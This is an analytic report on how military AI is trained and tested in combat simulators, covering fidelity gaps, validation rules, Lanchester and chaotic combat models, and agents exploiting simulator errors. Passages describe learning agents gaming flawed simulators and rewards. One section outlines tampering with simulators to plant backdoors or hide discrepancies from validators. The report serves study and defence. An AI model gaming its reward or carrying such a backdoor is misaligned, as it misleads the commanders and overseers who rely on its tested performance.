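# Reliability and Manipulation of the Simulators Used to Train and Test Military AI

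## How military AI is trained and tested in simulation

Armed forces train and test artificial intelligence in simulated combat because real combat is rare, costly and dangerous, and because current learning methods need far more practice than any exercise range can offer. A simulator is a computer model that takes the actions of simulated forces and calculates what happens next. For example, if a jet banks and a missile turns to follow it, the simulator calculates where both will be a fraction of a second later. Researchers have used simulators to train AI to control fighters, infantry and mixed strike forces, and military planners now want AI that can play through a war plan before anyone carries it out.

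The builders of a simulator leave out or merge some details of the world so that they can build and run it. This is called abstraction. Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the part of the world it represents, and it is usually uneven. For example, a program can get the lift and drag of an F-16 roughly right but omit ground crew fatigue. An AI trained in the program learns from both its accurate and inaccurate parts, so it may perform worse in the world than in simulation. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap.

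### A jet learning to evade a missile

In *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile*, Niu, Zhou and Xiong (2025) of the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, China, trained a simulated F-16 to escape a missile that it detects only 5 to 15 kilometres away. They used reinforcement learning, in which an AI system called an agent observes its situation, chooses actions, and learns by trial and error to choose those that earn more reward.

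The simulation advances 200 times per simulated second. At each step the agent receives the state, here twelve numbers: the jet's velocity in three directions, its roll, pitch and heading, and the missile's position and velocity relative to the jet. It answers with an action, four numbers that move the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle. The simulator then applies its transition rule, the part that decides which situation follows from an action. For the aircraft that rule is JSBSim, a flight simulator that models aerodynamics, propulsion and control systems. For the missile it is mostly one line:

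$$a_m = N\,V_c\,\dot{\lambda}$$

The missile commands an acceleration $a_m = N V_c \dot{\lambda}$, where $V_c$ is the closing speed, $\dot{\lambda}$ is the rate at which the line between missile and jet rotates, and $N$ is a constant that the researchers drew at random between 3 and 5. The missile therefore turns harder the faster the jet moves across its view, up to a limit of 40 to 50 g. The simulator returns the new state and a reward, a number that scores what just happened, and the loop starts again. Over thousands of runs, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation.

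In its standard form, the quantity that the algorithm tries to make as large as possible is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

$\pi$ is the policy, $P$ is the transition rule, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward for that pair, and $T$ is the last step of the run. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs, since starting positions and missiles vary. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

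Niu and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99, so at 200 steps per second, a reward one second away counts for about 13% of an immediate one. An agent with such a short horizon needs feedback at every moment, so in the close-range stage the researchers reward a bank angle near 85 degrees, a level nose and a fast-rotating line of sight to the missile. They give no reward for survival itself, and a hit matters only because it ends the run and stops further reward. The reward therefore builds in the researchers' own theory of how to dodge a missile, and the agent would learn that theory whether or not it was right.

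The finished system switches between three policies, depending on the missile's distance and direction. It escaped in 80.89% of tests, against 34.14% for an earlier learned strategy and 3.34% for the steep turn that human pilots traditionally fly. The comparison is informative because all three strategies faced the same simulated missiles. The 80.89% is harder to interpret on its own, since it depends on modelling choices that have little to do with flying. To make the threat harder, the researchers kept the missile at a constant speed, although a real one slows once its motor burns out. Other choices help the jet. It receives the missile's position and velocity directly, without the delays and errors of real sensors, and the warhead kills within 10 metres but does no damage beyond that. In one demonstration flight, the earlier learned strategy cleared the missile by 20.37 metres, which counted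 as an escape but would have been a loss with a 25-metre kill radius.

Each test stops after 25 seconds, the assumed working life of the missile. Suppose the missile starts 15 kilometres directly behind the jet at 800 metres per second, and the jet flies straight away from it at 280 metres per second. The gap closes at 520 metres per second, so the missile needs almost 29 seconds to reach the jet, and the jet survives without manoeuvring.

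### Kinds and levels of simulation

Military users classify simulations by whether the people and the equipment are real. *Evolving LVC to Include Evaluation of Human-AI Teaming Dynamics* (Loper and Sitterle, 2023) traces the scheme to a 1991 paper by the US general Paul Gorman. In a live simulation, real people operate real equipment, as when a pilot flies a jet on a pretend mission. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, such as a cockpit simulator. In a constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated equipment. The F-16 case is constructive, and so is most early training of agents, because a constructive simulation doesn't have to wait for a human and can run much faster than real time.

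The remaining category, simulated people operating real equipment, has no name because nobody had an example of it in 1991. AI pilots are now an example, since AI agents have flown VISTA, a modified F-16. Loper and Sitterle instead cite a 2020 dogfighting contest run by the US research agency DARPA, which fits poorly because the AI's jet was also simulated.

Analysts also sort simulators by how much of a war they cover. An engagement model represents one encounter, such as a jet against a missile. A mission model represents a task involving several kinds of unit, often over hours, and a campaign model covers weeks or months across a whole theatre. Broader models usually include less detail. Builders often feed them results from narrower models, so a mission model may replace a duel with one probability. The missile-evasion result could enter a larger model as "81% survive", and users of that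 model would not see the 10-metre radius or the 25-second clock behind the figure.

At mission level, the omissions concern people and supplies more than physics. The British consultancy Frazer-Nash trained agents in its own simulator, RET, for a project of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, by Chance, Pender and colleagues, describes the simulator with unusual candour. The map measures 200 by 100 kilometres, time moves in ten-second steps, and a unit can move to a neighbouring two-kilometre cell or use its weapon. RET models communications, so units know only what they learn from sensors and messages, and one side has a jammer. It leaves out experience, morale, health, fatigue, maintenance, fuel, food and water. The lack of food hardly matters in a scenario that lasts one simulated hour, but the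 lack of fuel matters more for a force made up largely of aircraft. Without morale in the simulator, agents are also never trained against an enemy that might give up.

Some simulators include much more detail. JCATS, a US simulator, follows individual soldiers, vehicles and weapons. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which develops it, users can give buildings several storeys, windows and lockable doors, and can set the moonlight. A companion program adds civilian traffic and refugee movements. *JCATS Path Forward* (Piscotty, 2023) still listed cyber operations, hypersonic weapons and space among the areas for possible development or expansion.

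Campaign models face a different difficulty. Joseph Chretien, a retired US Army simulation officer, observes that some operational wargames make logistics important but fewer make it decisive ([a wargame being an exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face their consequences); the remark comes from

*What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (Chretien, 2026) describes repeated runs of a wargame about military supply. An agent trained in a game where supply rarely affects the outcome will learn to use supplies freely. A campaign's aims are even harder to program. A commander has to know when starting a battle is a proportionate response and how it will affect the government's wider goals. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) calls converting such judgement into metrics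 for an AI "a non-trivial, possibly infeasible, task". If this is right, a better map would not help much, because the agent's reward would still lack that judgement.

### One simulator for training and testing

Developers often test an agent in the simulator it was trained in, mostly for practical reasons. Connecting a learning algorithm to a military simulator takes a lot of work, so the obvious place to test the agent is the simulator it already works with. Abmarl's *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation* describes how a Livermore team connected a learning algorithm to JCATS. The interactive mode of JCATS runs slowly enough for humans to follow, which is too slow for learning, and its batch mode is fast but accepts only plans written in advance. The team therefore built a new interface, ran 256 copies of JCATS for ten days and collected 136 million training steps to teach one infantry unit to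 walk through a maze of buildings and fences. They had already picked the reward and the observations in a crude grid world that ran 300 times faster.

The trouble with this is easy to write down. Let $P$ be the way the world behaves, $\hat{P}$ the simulator's transition rule, and $\hat{\pi}$ the policy that comes out of training. A commander wants to know $J_P(\hat{\pi})$, the score in the world. Tests in the training simulator measure $J_{\hat{P}}(\hat{\pi})$. The difference is

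$$\Delta = J_{\hat{P}}(\hat{\pi}) - J_P(\hat{\pi})$$

and no number of simulated tests reveals it. By the intervals that Niu and colleagues list, they flew about 72,000 tests of each strategy, enough to shrink the sampling error to a fraction of a percentage point. The error that comes from a constant-speed missile stays exactly where it was.

Training also tends to increase $\Delta$. The algorithm keeps whatever scores well, and a policy can score well because it is good or because it takes advantage of a mistake in $\hat{P}$. Learned behaviour that relies on such a mistake is called simulator exploitation, and a test with the same mistake will also reward it.

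Changing the simulator between training and testing exposes some of this. Niu and colleagues varied the missile's speed, agility and direction during training. This is a form of domain randomisation, which means varying a simulator's settings so that the agent does not depend on one version of them. They then gave the missile a guidance law that the agent had never encountered, one that also reacts to the jet's acceleration, and the success rate fell from 80.89% to 75.63%. That result is somewhat reassuring, but the constant speed, the 10-metre radius and the perfect tracking were the same in both tests.

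Air-combat programmes go through a series of tests before they fly. *Training Environment for High Performance* (2025) describes a progression from software-only simulation to simulation with the aircraft's hardware connected, and eventually to flights in VISTA. Flight replaces the simulated aerodynamics with real ones, but VISTA lacks real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. These flights check the simulated enemy least, and it is probably also the part of any combat simulator that its builders know least about. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) lists transfer to real platforms among the field's persistent challenges.

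### Verification, validation and accreditation

Defence ministries decide whether to trust a simulator through verification, validation and accreditation. Verification is checking that a program and its data match the developer's description and specifications. Validation is checking that a simulator matches the world well enough for a stated use. Accreditation is official permission to use a simulator for a stated purpose. AcqNotes' *Verification Validation and Accreditation* reproduces the longer US definitions.

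A Norwegian simulator shows why the distinction between verification and validation matters. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that leaves out gravity and air pressure, and approximates an aircraft's limits by capping its acceleration and turning rate, so that it runs fast enough for machine learning. The program passes verification if its specification also leaves out gravity, but whether it passes validation depends on its use. In the paper's experiment, an agent learned to hold formation beside another aircraft at a fixed altitude of 5,000 metres. Gravity matters little for that task, but it would matter much more for a jet diving away from a missile.

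US rules also tie a simulation's credibility to its purpose. Guidance from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, requires the full process for each specific intended use, with special validation requirements for some simulations, including those of foreign forces and threats. Approval for training pilots should therefore not carry over to training an AI agent. Pilots do game their simulators, and Strand and colleagues note that predictable computer-controlled opponents encourage this. But a pilot flies a few dozen sessions supervised by an instructor, while a learning algorithm makes millions of attempts, most of them unobserved.

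The current US documents date from 2024. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) sets the general policy and covers data as well as software. Two manuals followed in December. *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) applies the process to simulators that support operational and live-fire tests, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs the testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems themselves.

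### What is in use and what is planned

Much American work on air combat runs on AFSIM, a simulation framework that the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) maintains and gives free of charge to government agencies and eligible defence companies. Users assemble aircraft, sensors and weapons from parts, which range from detailed physics to simple effects, according to AFRL's handout *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022). Fidelity therefore depends on the parts the user chose, and readers learn little about it from being told only that an agent trained in AFSIM. The handout lists advanced air-to-air combat but only basic ground, surface and undersea warfare. AFSIM also connects to Python, the usual language of machine learning, according to DSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre. One master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Team Based Air Combat Maneuvering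 Decisions* (2024), used AFSIM to train a pair of drones with directed-energy weapons to fight another pair.

JCATS is older and more widespread, with users in NATO and more than 30 countries, and it can simulate up to about 200,000 objects. It is still used mainly to train people.

Two newer American projects would bring AI closer to planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead one of them, Thunderforge, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* reported that Thunderforge's language models would help draft plans and run AI wargames of alternative courses of action, initially for the US commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Scale AI promised that the tools would stay under human oversight. That promise covers who approves a plan but not whether the wargame behind it was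 sound, which an officer who sees only the result would struggle to judge.

Ender's Foundry is one of seven lead projects in the US military AI strategy of January 2026. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* describes it in one sentence, as a project to accelerate AI-enabled simulation and the feedback loops between simulation, development and operations to stay ahead of adversaries who use AI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office uses the same wording. Faster feedback from operations could improve fidelity if people use it to correct the simulator, but the public description is about speed and does not mention validation.

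The Marine Corps' "Mindgame" tournament, scheduled from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, sets service members against an AI agent from the company Strategy Robot in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier groups (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*). The tournament runs on Command Professional Edition, from the same commercial software family that the British team used.

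That British project aimed, more specifically than the American ones, to show a commander how an enemy might respond to a plan. Chance and colleagues trained agents to play Red, the enemy, in two simulators. In RET, Red reached a 91% chance of winning against a superior Blue force after 17,587 practice campaigns. In Command, which models weapons and sensors in far more detail, Blue followed a fixed plan, and licence fees were a drawback. The team ran 128 copies of RET at once but only three of Command, and completed 40 million training steps in RET and 10.8 million in Command. Cost and speed both favour training in the less detailed simulator. The team sensibly intended RET to work alongside a more detailed tool, but the 91% result comes from RET, which does not model fuel or morale.

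LEAD, from Norway's defence research establishment, grew out of pilot training, where instructors lose time steering computer-controlled opponents by hand. Its replaceable parts may be its most useful feature. An agent can learn quickly in a simple simulator and then move to a more detailed one through a standard connection. The designers hope that exposure to several simulators will narrow the gap between simulation and reality, though this works only to the extent that the simulators make different mistakes.

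The Chinese missile-evasion work is university research. The engineers used the same learning algorithm as the British and Norwegian teams, with an American aircraft model. The work provides little evidence about which simulators the People's Liberation Army trains its systems in or how it approves them.

### Honest error and deliberate alteration

The problems described so far are honest errors, or honest simplifications that cause errors when someone uses the simulator for the wrong purpose. The builders left out gravity or fuel for a reason and usually wrote it down. Someone could also deliberately change the simulator, its data or the reward so that an agent learns the wrong thing, or so that a test does not show what the agent has learned. Ordinary features make this possible. JCATS users define the performance of weapons, sensors and vehicles themselves, and AFSIM reads its scenarios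 from plain text files and accepts plug-ins from a large community. These features also make the tools useful, and their existence is not evidence that anyone has misused them.

An honest error in the simulator and deliberate tampering look alike to the agent, since in both cases $\hat{P}$ differs from $P$ and the reward comes from $\hat{P}$. Tampering is harder for the people checking the simulator to detect. Honest errors occur where the builders ran short of time, money or knowledge, and a comparison with field data has a fair chance of finding the common ones. An attacker can choose a change that affects only a situation too rare for validators to sample, or one that plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. An attacker who can also alter the field data can make the comparison show no discrepancy.

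## What mathematical models of combat reveal about hidden outcomes

A reader can usually tell from a simulator's documentation whether it omits fuel or gravity. The effects of merging several units into one, or of replacing a commander's judgement with a fixed rule, are harder to see. Either choice can change who wins without making anything look wrong, and a large simulator has too many parts for anyone to trace the cause. Analysts have therefore studied the problem in models small enough to solve on paper or to run billions of times.

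### Lanchester's square law

In October 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published an article on the concentration of force, which became a chapter of Lanchester's *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). With modern firearms, Lanchester reasoned, every soldier can shoot at any enemy, so a side's losses per minute depend on how many enemies are shooting. Let $B$ and $R$ be the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers still fighting, $\beta$ the rate at which one Blue soldier knocks out Red soldiers, and $\rho$ the rate at which one Red soldier knocks out Blue soldiers. Then

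$$\frac{dB}{dt}=-\rho R,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=-\beta B$$

Multiply the Blue equation by $2\beta B$ and the Red one by $2\rho R$. Both right-hand sides become $-2\beta\rho BR$, which means that $\beta B^2$ and $\rho R^2$ shrink at the same speed and the difference between them never changes:

$$\beta B^2-\rho R^2=\text{constant}$$

If the constant is positive, Red reaches zero while Blue still has soldiers left, so Blue wins. An army's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of its soldiers and to the square of their number, so an army outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to match its enemy. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the example of a force half the enemy's size that loses even though its soldiers are three times as effective.

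Now suppose that the soldiers are equally good. If 1,000 Blue meet 1,000 Red, the constant is zero, both armies shrink together, and the battle is a draw. But suppose Red arrives as two groups of 500, and Blue finishes with one before the other appears:

$$\sqrt{1000^2-500^2}\approx 866,\qquad \sqrt{866^2-500^2}\approx 707$$

Blue wins both fights and destroys an army of its own size, with about 707 of its 1,000 soldiers left. Red does even worse if it splits into more groups. MacKay's general formula gives Blue $1000\sqrt{1-1/N}$ survivors against $N$ equal groups arriving one after another, or about 949 if there are ten. But MacKay points out that if both armies divide and fight two identical battles at the same time, the result is the same as in one big battle, so Red loses because its groups arrive at different times.

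A simulator that merges the two Red groups into one unit cannot represent that interval. With 1,000 on each side, it returns a draw, even though it uses the same attrition law as the detailed calculation.

The effect of dividing an army depends on the kind of fighting. Lanchester contrasted modern fire with ancient combat, in which each swordsman fights one opponent and any extra men wait behind the line. There, Blue loses about 500 men in beating 500 Red, and the next fight starts even, so dividing the army makes almost no difference. The same holds for fire aimed at an area instead of at individuals. Real battles also fit the square law poorly. MacKay reports that when analysts fitted more flexible versions of the equations to battles such as Kursk and the Ardennes, the best-fitting exponents varied enormously. The model's figure of 707 survivors is therefore unlikely to hold in a real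 battle, but the example still proves that total strength can fail to determine the winner even when every other assumption in the model is true.

### What else disappears when a simulator merges units

Planners have long used a rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break even against a prepared position. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, examined how this rule changes when a model moves from a single sector of the front to a whole theatre. Under the square law, a 3:1 break-even point means that each defender is worth nine attackers in firepower. If both sides spread their forces evenly and conditions are the same everywhere, the theatre also follows a square law. But attackers usually concentrate their forces, which lowers the break-even ratio for the theatre to about 1.5:1.

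Suppose a defender holds ten sectors with 100 soldiers in each, and the attacker has 1,500 soldiers. The attacker can put 300 in each of four sectors and 50 in each of the other six to keep the defenders there busy. The attacker then outnumbers the defender 3:1 in the four sectors where it wants to break through, but only 1.5:1 overall. A theatre model that applied the 3:1 rule to the totals would predict that the attack fails.

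Davis considers merging reasonable if a division has time between battles to combine damaged units and take up new positions, because a model can then treat it as one body again. If two intense battles come a few hours apart, the division starts the second in the state it ended the first, and merging throws away important information. The 866 Blue soldiers are in this position when the other Red column appears.

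Totals can mislead in missile defence as well. *Probabilistic Dependencies in Combat Models*, Davis's appendix to a US National Academies study, describes a case with ten targets, ten perfect interceptors and ten perfect attacking missiles. If the defender assigns one interceptor to each target, the attacker can send two missiles at each of five targets and destroy all five. A model that only compares ten missiles with ten interceptors predicts no losses.

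The same appendix warns against multiplying probabilities as if events were independent. The missile-evasion result of Niu and colleagues illustrates the problem. Suppose a mission model uses 81% as each jet's chance of survival and sends in four jets. If their fates are independent, all four survive about 43% of the time. But if survival depends on whether the enemy's missile has a weakness that the learned manoeuvre exploits, all four might survive 81% of the time and all four die the other 19%. The average number of survivors is 3.24 in both cases, so a commander who saw only that average could not tell frequent small losses from the occasional loss of all four jets.

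No general correction is known for such errors. In *Experiments in Variable Resolution Combat Modeling*, Hillestad, Owen and Blumenthal (1993) ran identical battles through models with different levels of detail. They could rescale the coarser models to match but found no way to predict the right scaling in advance, and intuition about causes was frequently wrong. Models with and without chance events gave the most different results when the sides were almost evenly matched. This matters because planners on a limited budget often want to know what force is just enough.

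Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver reasonably argue in *Combat Modeling Issues* that most criticisms of Lanchester's equations don't apply to Pentagon simulations, which also track terrain, preparation, tactics and many other factors, and use such an equation at most locally, with changing coefficients. An aggregate law may also hold even when the simple explanation behind it is false. The ideal gas law, for example, does not depend on molecules being billiard balls. The three still judged the larger American models of the 1990s overaggregated and almost exclusively deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always gave the same result, and they did not know when the averaging worked.

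### How thresholds and delays change the winner

Merging units hides outcomes that a more detailed model would show. Adding decisions to a model creates a different problem, non-monotonicity, in which giving one side more forces or better weapons makes its outcome worse. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) demonstrated this at the US research institute RAND in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*. They started from square-law attrition, let each side call for reinforcements or withdraw depending on how the battle was going, and found widespread non-monotonicity.

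The model has 18 settings, nine for each side. Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing Non-Monotonicities in Combat Models*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists the original values:

| Setting | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Losses per time step | Red's strength ÷ 2,048 | Blue's strength ÷ 512 |
| Calls for reinforcements when | Red/Blue ratio is 4 or more, or Blue is below 80% of its starting strength | Red/Blue ratio is 2.5 or less, or Red is below 80% of its starting strength |
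| Withdraws when | ratio is 10 or more, or Blue is below 70% | ratio is 1.5 or less, or Red is below 70% |
| Reinforcements | up to 5 blocks of 300, each arriving after 70 steps | the same |

A Blue soldier is therefore four times as effective as a Red one. Without the decision rules, the two sides would be evenly matched if Red had twice as many soldiers as Blue.

Against 450 Blue soldiers, a Red army that starts with 1,120 soldiers is larger at step 70 than one that starts with 1,130. These figures come from applying the published settings and assume that a side waits for one block of reinforcements before asking for another. The army of 1,120 has 2.49 times Blue's strength, just under Red's threshold of 2.5, so it calls for help immediately. The army of 1,130 has 2.51 times Blue's strength and does not call. Both ratios are above the break-even value of two, so fighting raises them, and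 the army of 1,130 moves further from the condition that would bring it help. When the reinforcements arrive at step 70, the army that started with 1,120 has about 1,360 soldiers, and the one that started with 1,130 has about 1,070.

The larger army goes on to lose. At about step 175, Blue drops below 360, which is 80% of its starting strength, and calls for reinforcements. They arrive 70 steps later and cut the ratio from 2.9 to 1.51. Red finally calls for reinforcements too, but the ratio is now below two and falling. About ten steps later the ratio reaches 1.5 and Red withdraws, with its reinforcements still 60 steps away.

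The army that began with ten fewer soldiers is still fighting at that point and has nearly won. Its additional troops wear Blue down faster, and Blue has about 316 soldiers left when its own reinforcements arrive. Blue would have withdrawn if it had fallen below 315, which would have happened if the reinforcements had taken 75 steps to arrive instead of 70.

Between decisions, troop numbers change smoothly under the attrition equations, so a difference of ten soldiers between two battles stays close to ten. But if that difference takes only one battle across a threshold, that battle gains 300 soldiers or ends. Reinforcements arrive after a delay, when the situation has changed, and may push either side over another threshold. After a few such crossings, two battles that started almost identically can be completely different. Dewar and colleagues traced the reversals in their model to this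 extreme sensitivity to the starting point, which is called chaos.

Vinyard found a case in which a computer's rounding errors affected the outcome after 3,278 steps, even with standard double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits. *Dynamical instability in combat models* also lists computer arithmetic among the causes of instability, along with the timing of threshold crossings.

### How common the reversals are

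Vinyard mapped the winner for Blue starting strengths from 10 to 2,000 and Red strengths from 10 to 3,500, in steps of ten. One such map, or response surface, takes 69,451 battles. When Blue starts with 900 soldiers, the results look sensible, as Red starts to win at about 2,800 soldiers and keeps winning as its numbers rise. But when Blue starts with 450, raising Red from 700 to 1,800 changes the winner back and forth many times. This disorder occurs only when Blue has fewer than about 500 soldiers and Red fewer than about 1,800, so an analyst who tested only larger armies would miss it.

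Vinyard tested whether that corner was unusual by varying each of the nine matching pairs of Blue and Red settings in turn. Repeating this for 16 combinations of the other settings produced 144 surfaces and took about ten million battles. Non-monotonic regions appeared in 78 of the surfaces, including all 16 for starting strength, all 16 for reinforcement delay, and 15 of 16 for attrition rates. None appeared for either kind of withdrawal threshold.

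The 54% is not an estimate for combat models in general, because Vinyard kept the settings close to the original ones to preserve the contest between a small effective force and a large weak one. A surface also counted toward the 54% even if it was mostly orderly. But the search does show that what Dewar and colleagues found was not limited to one unusual set of numbers.

Larger models have the same features. In 2000 a team led by the analyst Saeger reported non-monotonic results from VIC, a US Army combat model, and checked the obvious explanations. According to Vinyard, both the code and the data were correct. Verification would therefore have found nothing to fix.

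Searching a large model thoroughly is also impractical. Vinyard calculated that trying just two values of each of the 18 settings, with enough repetition to measure the effect of chance, would take about 18 trillion battles, or 249 years on a personal computer of the time. Modern hardware can run that many battles for the Dewar model, but it cannot search a simulator with thousands of variables this way, because each additional two-valued setting doubles the work.

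### Better rules and random variation

Some analysts replied that the decision rules were simply bad. Cooper showed in 1994 that a small change made the reversals disappear in the part of the model under discussion. The change was to have a side count its reserves, as well as the troops already fighting, when deciding whether to withdraw. A sensible commander would do this, and in the example above it would stop Red from leaving while 300 soldiers were on the way. Huber and Tolk argued in the same year that the problem largely disappears if the rules are tied to a mission and can change as the battle develops. Fixed thresholds on the current force ratio take no account of what the commander is trying to achieve.

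Both replies weaken the claim that reinforcement decisions inevitably produce chaos, but they are less useful as a general fix. Someone has to notice the reversals before changing the rule, and in a large simulator the rule at fault may be one of hundreds. Modelers may also be tempted to keep adjusting the rules until the output looks reasonable, which would remove real surprises along with false ones.

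The other common remedy is to add randomness. The simulator draws a slightly different threshold or kill rate for every run, and the analyst reports how often each side wins. A sharp border between "Red wins" and "Blue wins" becomes a gradual change in probability, and narrow stripes of victory and defeat tend to blur together. The analyst Louer recalled using this approach on a US Army model in 1971. Allen, Gillogly and Dewar answered in 1993 with an example in which random thresholds made the reversals worse. Cooper objected that other limits in their example had kept those thresholds from taking effect.

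Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, found that the outcome depends on where the analyst puts the randomness and how much there is. Vinyard, whose thesis Lucas supervised, then tested 64 combinations of fixed and random settings, repeating every battle 1,000 times, for about 4.4 billion runs in all. Randomness in the attrition rates reduced measured non-monotonicity the most, by an average factor of about 10,000. Some other combinations increased it a hundredfold.

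The amount of noise behind the factor of 10,000 is hard to interpret. Vinyard gives the attrition rates a standard deviation of one tenth of the square root of their mean. Applied to a rate of 1/2,048, this would be about 4.5 times the rate itself, and many draws would be negative, meaning that a force would gain soldiers when fired upon. Applied to the divisor 2,048, it would be only 0.2%. If noise that small removed the reversals, it would be an impressive remedy, but the larger noise would blur almost any pattern, including real ones.

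*'Structural Variance' or 'Non-Monotonicity' effects in combat models* (2003), a review of the debate, concludes that random features do much to reduce these effects but make results more variable, so analysts need better-designed experiments to detect a real difference. In an evenly matched fight, 1,000 runs give an estimate of a tactic's chance of winning with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Telling apart two tactics whose chances differ by one point takes roughly 20,000 runs of each. The review also calls most knowledge of the subject unsystematic and anecdotal, which is fair because the debate took place largely through letters and counterexamples.

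### Whether the chaos belongs to war or to the model

If real battles are chaotic, a simulator that removes all chaos is also inaccurate. Vinyard quotes the proverb in which a war is lost for want of a nail, and thinks that a model with some chaos seems more realistic than one without. The 2003 review offers better support. It attributes non-monotonicity mainly to how models represent decisions and resource allocation, and suggests that many of these features occur in historical battles. Commanders sometimes commit reserves late, and armies sometimes break suddenly.

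However, some of the chaos clearly comes from the programming. Rounding errors have no counterpart on a battlefield, and no real army withdraws because the force ratio has moved from 1.501 to 1.500. *Convergence, oscillations, and chaos in a discrete model of combat* (2002) shows mathematically that, in the model it analyses, such a discontinuity in the defender's withdrawal strategy allows a battle to settle down, oscillate or become chaotic.

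Dewar and colleagues left open whether war is chaotic, and no later work has settled the question. For many uses, the answer matters less than it seems. Even if war is chaotic, a chaotic simulator can at best get the degree of uncertainty right, because its particular reversals depend on exact values such as a 70-step delay and a block of 300. Real chaos might make a battle between 450 and about 1,100 soldiers unpredictable, but it would give no reason to believe that 1,120 is a better number than 1,130.

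This also limits what we can learn from simulating a single historical battle. Nobody knows the starting positions, strengths and intentions exactly, and in a chaotic system small errors in them grow until they determine the result. A simulation may therefore reproduce the recorded winner by luck, especially if its builder adjusted the settings to get that result. It may also describe the fighting well but produce the wrong winner, since the historical record contains only one of the possible outcomes. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the unsatisfactory match between Lanchester-type simulations of particular battles and the documented results to random effects.

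Synthetic data, which a simulator generates for training AI when records are scarce, have the same weakness. A million runs of one reconstructed battle share the same guesses about terrain, orders and morale, so they are not a million independent examples. The data would be better if they covered many different battles and varied the starting conditions across the full range the evidence allows. This would produce a distribution of outcomes, which is a more modest result than an account of how a battle went.

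### What a learning agent would pick up

Combat modellers rarely claim that their models predict actual losses. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), the journal version of the RAND study, observes that many instead claim their models are good at showing which of two options is better. That requires monotonic outcomes, because otherwise a stronger force may do worse only because of where a threshold falls in the model. Reinforcement learning depends on the same claim, since the simulator must rank an agent's tactics correctly even if it misestimates the agent's chance of winning.

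Suppose an agent commands Red in the Dewar model and can choose how many soldiers to send against 450 Blue. It would learn that sending 1,120 keeps it in the fight and sending 1,130 leads to an early withdrawal, so it would choose the smaller force. This choice is correct within the simulator, and if the simulator is deterministic, every repetition would confirm it. A human analyst who saw the two results side by side would probably suspect the model, but the agent has only the reward to learn from. *'Structural variance', randomisation strategies and the design of experiments using combat models* (2003) warns that irregular output makes it difficult to generalise from any one set of runs. This difficulty extends to trained policies, which generalise from their training runs.

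Merging units causes a failure that is harder to notice. Suppose an agent commands the 1,000 Red soldiers in a simulator that combines both groups regardless of when they arrive. Waiting to assemble them has no benefit there, so if the reward includes any penalty for delay, the agent will learn to send each group as soon as it is ready. Against an opponent who can fight the groups one at a time, that policy loses the whole army and inflicts only 293 casualties. Tests in the same simulator would not reveal the problem because they would show a draw every time.

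Domain randomisation helps with the Red army's missing ten soldiers, because the threshold changes from run to run. It doesn't help with the merged columns, because adding noise to the kill rates can't restore an arrival time that the simulator never stored. The developer has to add that detail or train and test the agent in a simulator that has it.

These models also show that an attacker might need to change very little. Raising the reinforcement delay from 70 steps to 75 reverses the result of the battle that began with 1,120 Red soldiers, and a reviewer could easily accept either number as a reasonable estimate. Checking that each input is plausible would not catch the change. A reviewer would have to run the simulator across the plausible range and see whether the preferred tactic stayed the same.

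## Experiments with learning agents in combat simulators

Researchers have trained many agents in combat simulators, and some of these agents found errors that the simulators' builders had missed. An agent doesn't have to be clever to do this, because training tests very many policies and keeps the ones with the highest simulated scores, which favours any policy that the simulator overrates.

### How choosing the best policy inflates its score

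Suppose a developer trains $K$ policies that would perform equally well in the real world, each with a true score of $q$. The simulator gives policy $i$ the score $q+\varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the developer picked a policy at random, its score would be right on average. But developers pick the policy with the highest score, and that score tends to be too high.

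The largest of $K$ errors is below $\sigma x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^K$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest error, and averaging over that density gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i\,(q+\varepsilon_i)\right]=q+\sigma m_K,\qquad m_K=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,K\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx$$

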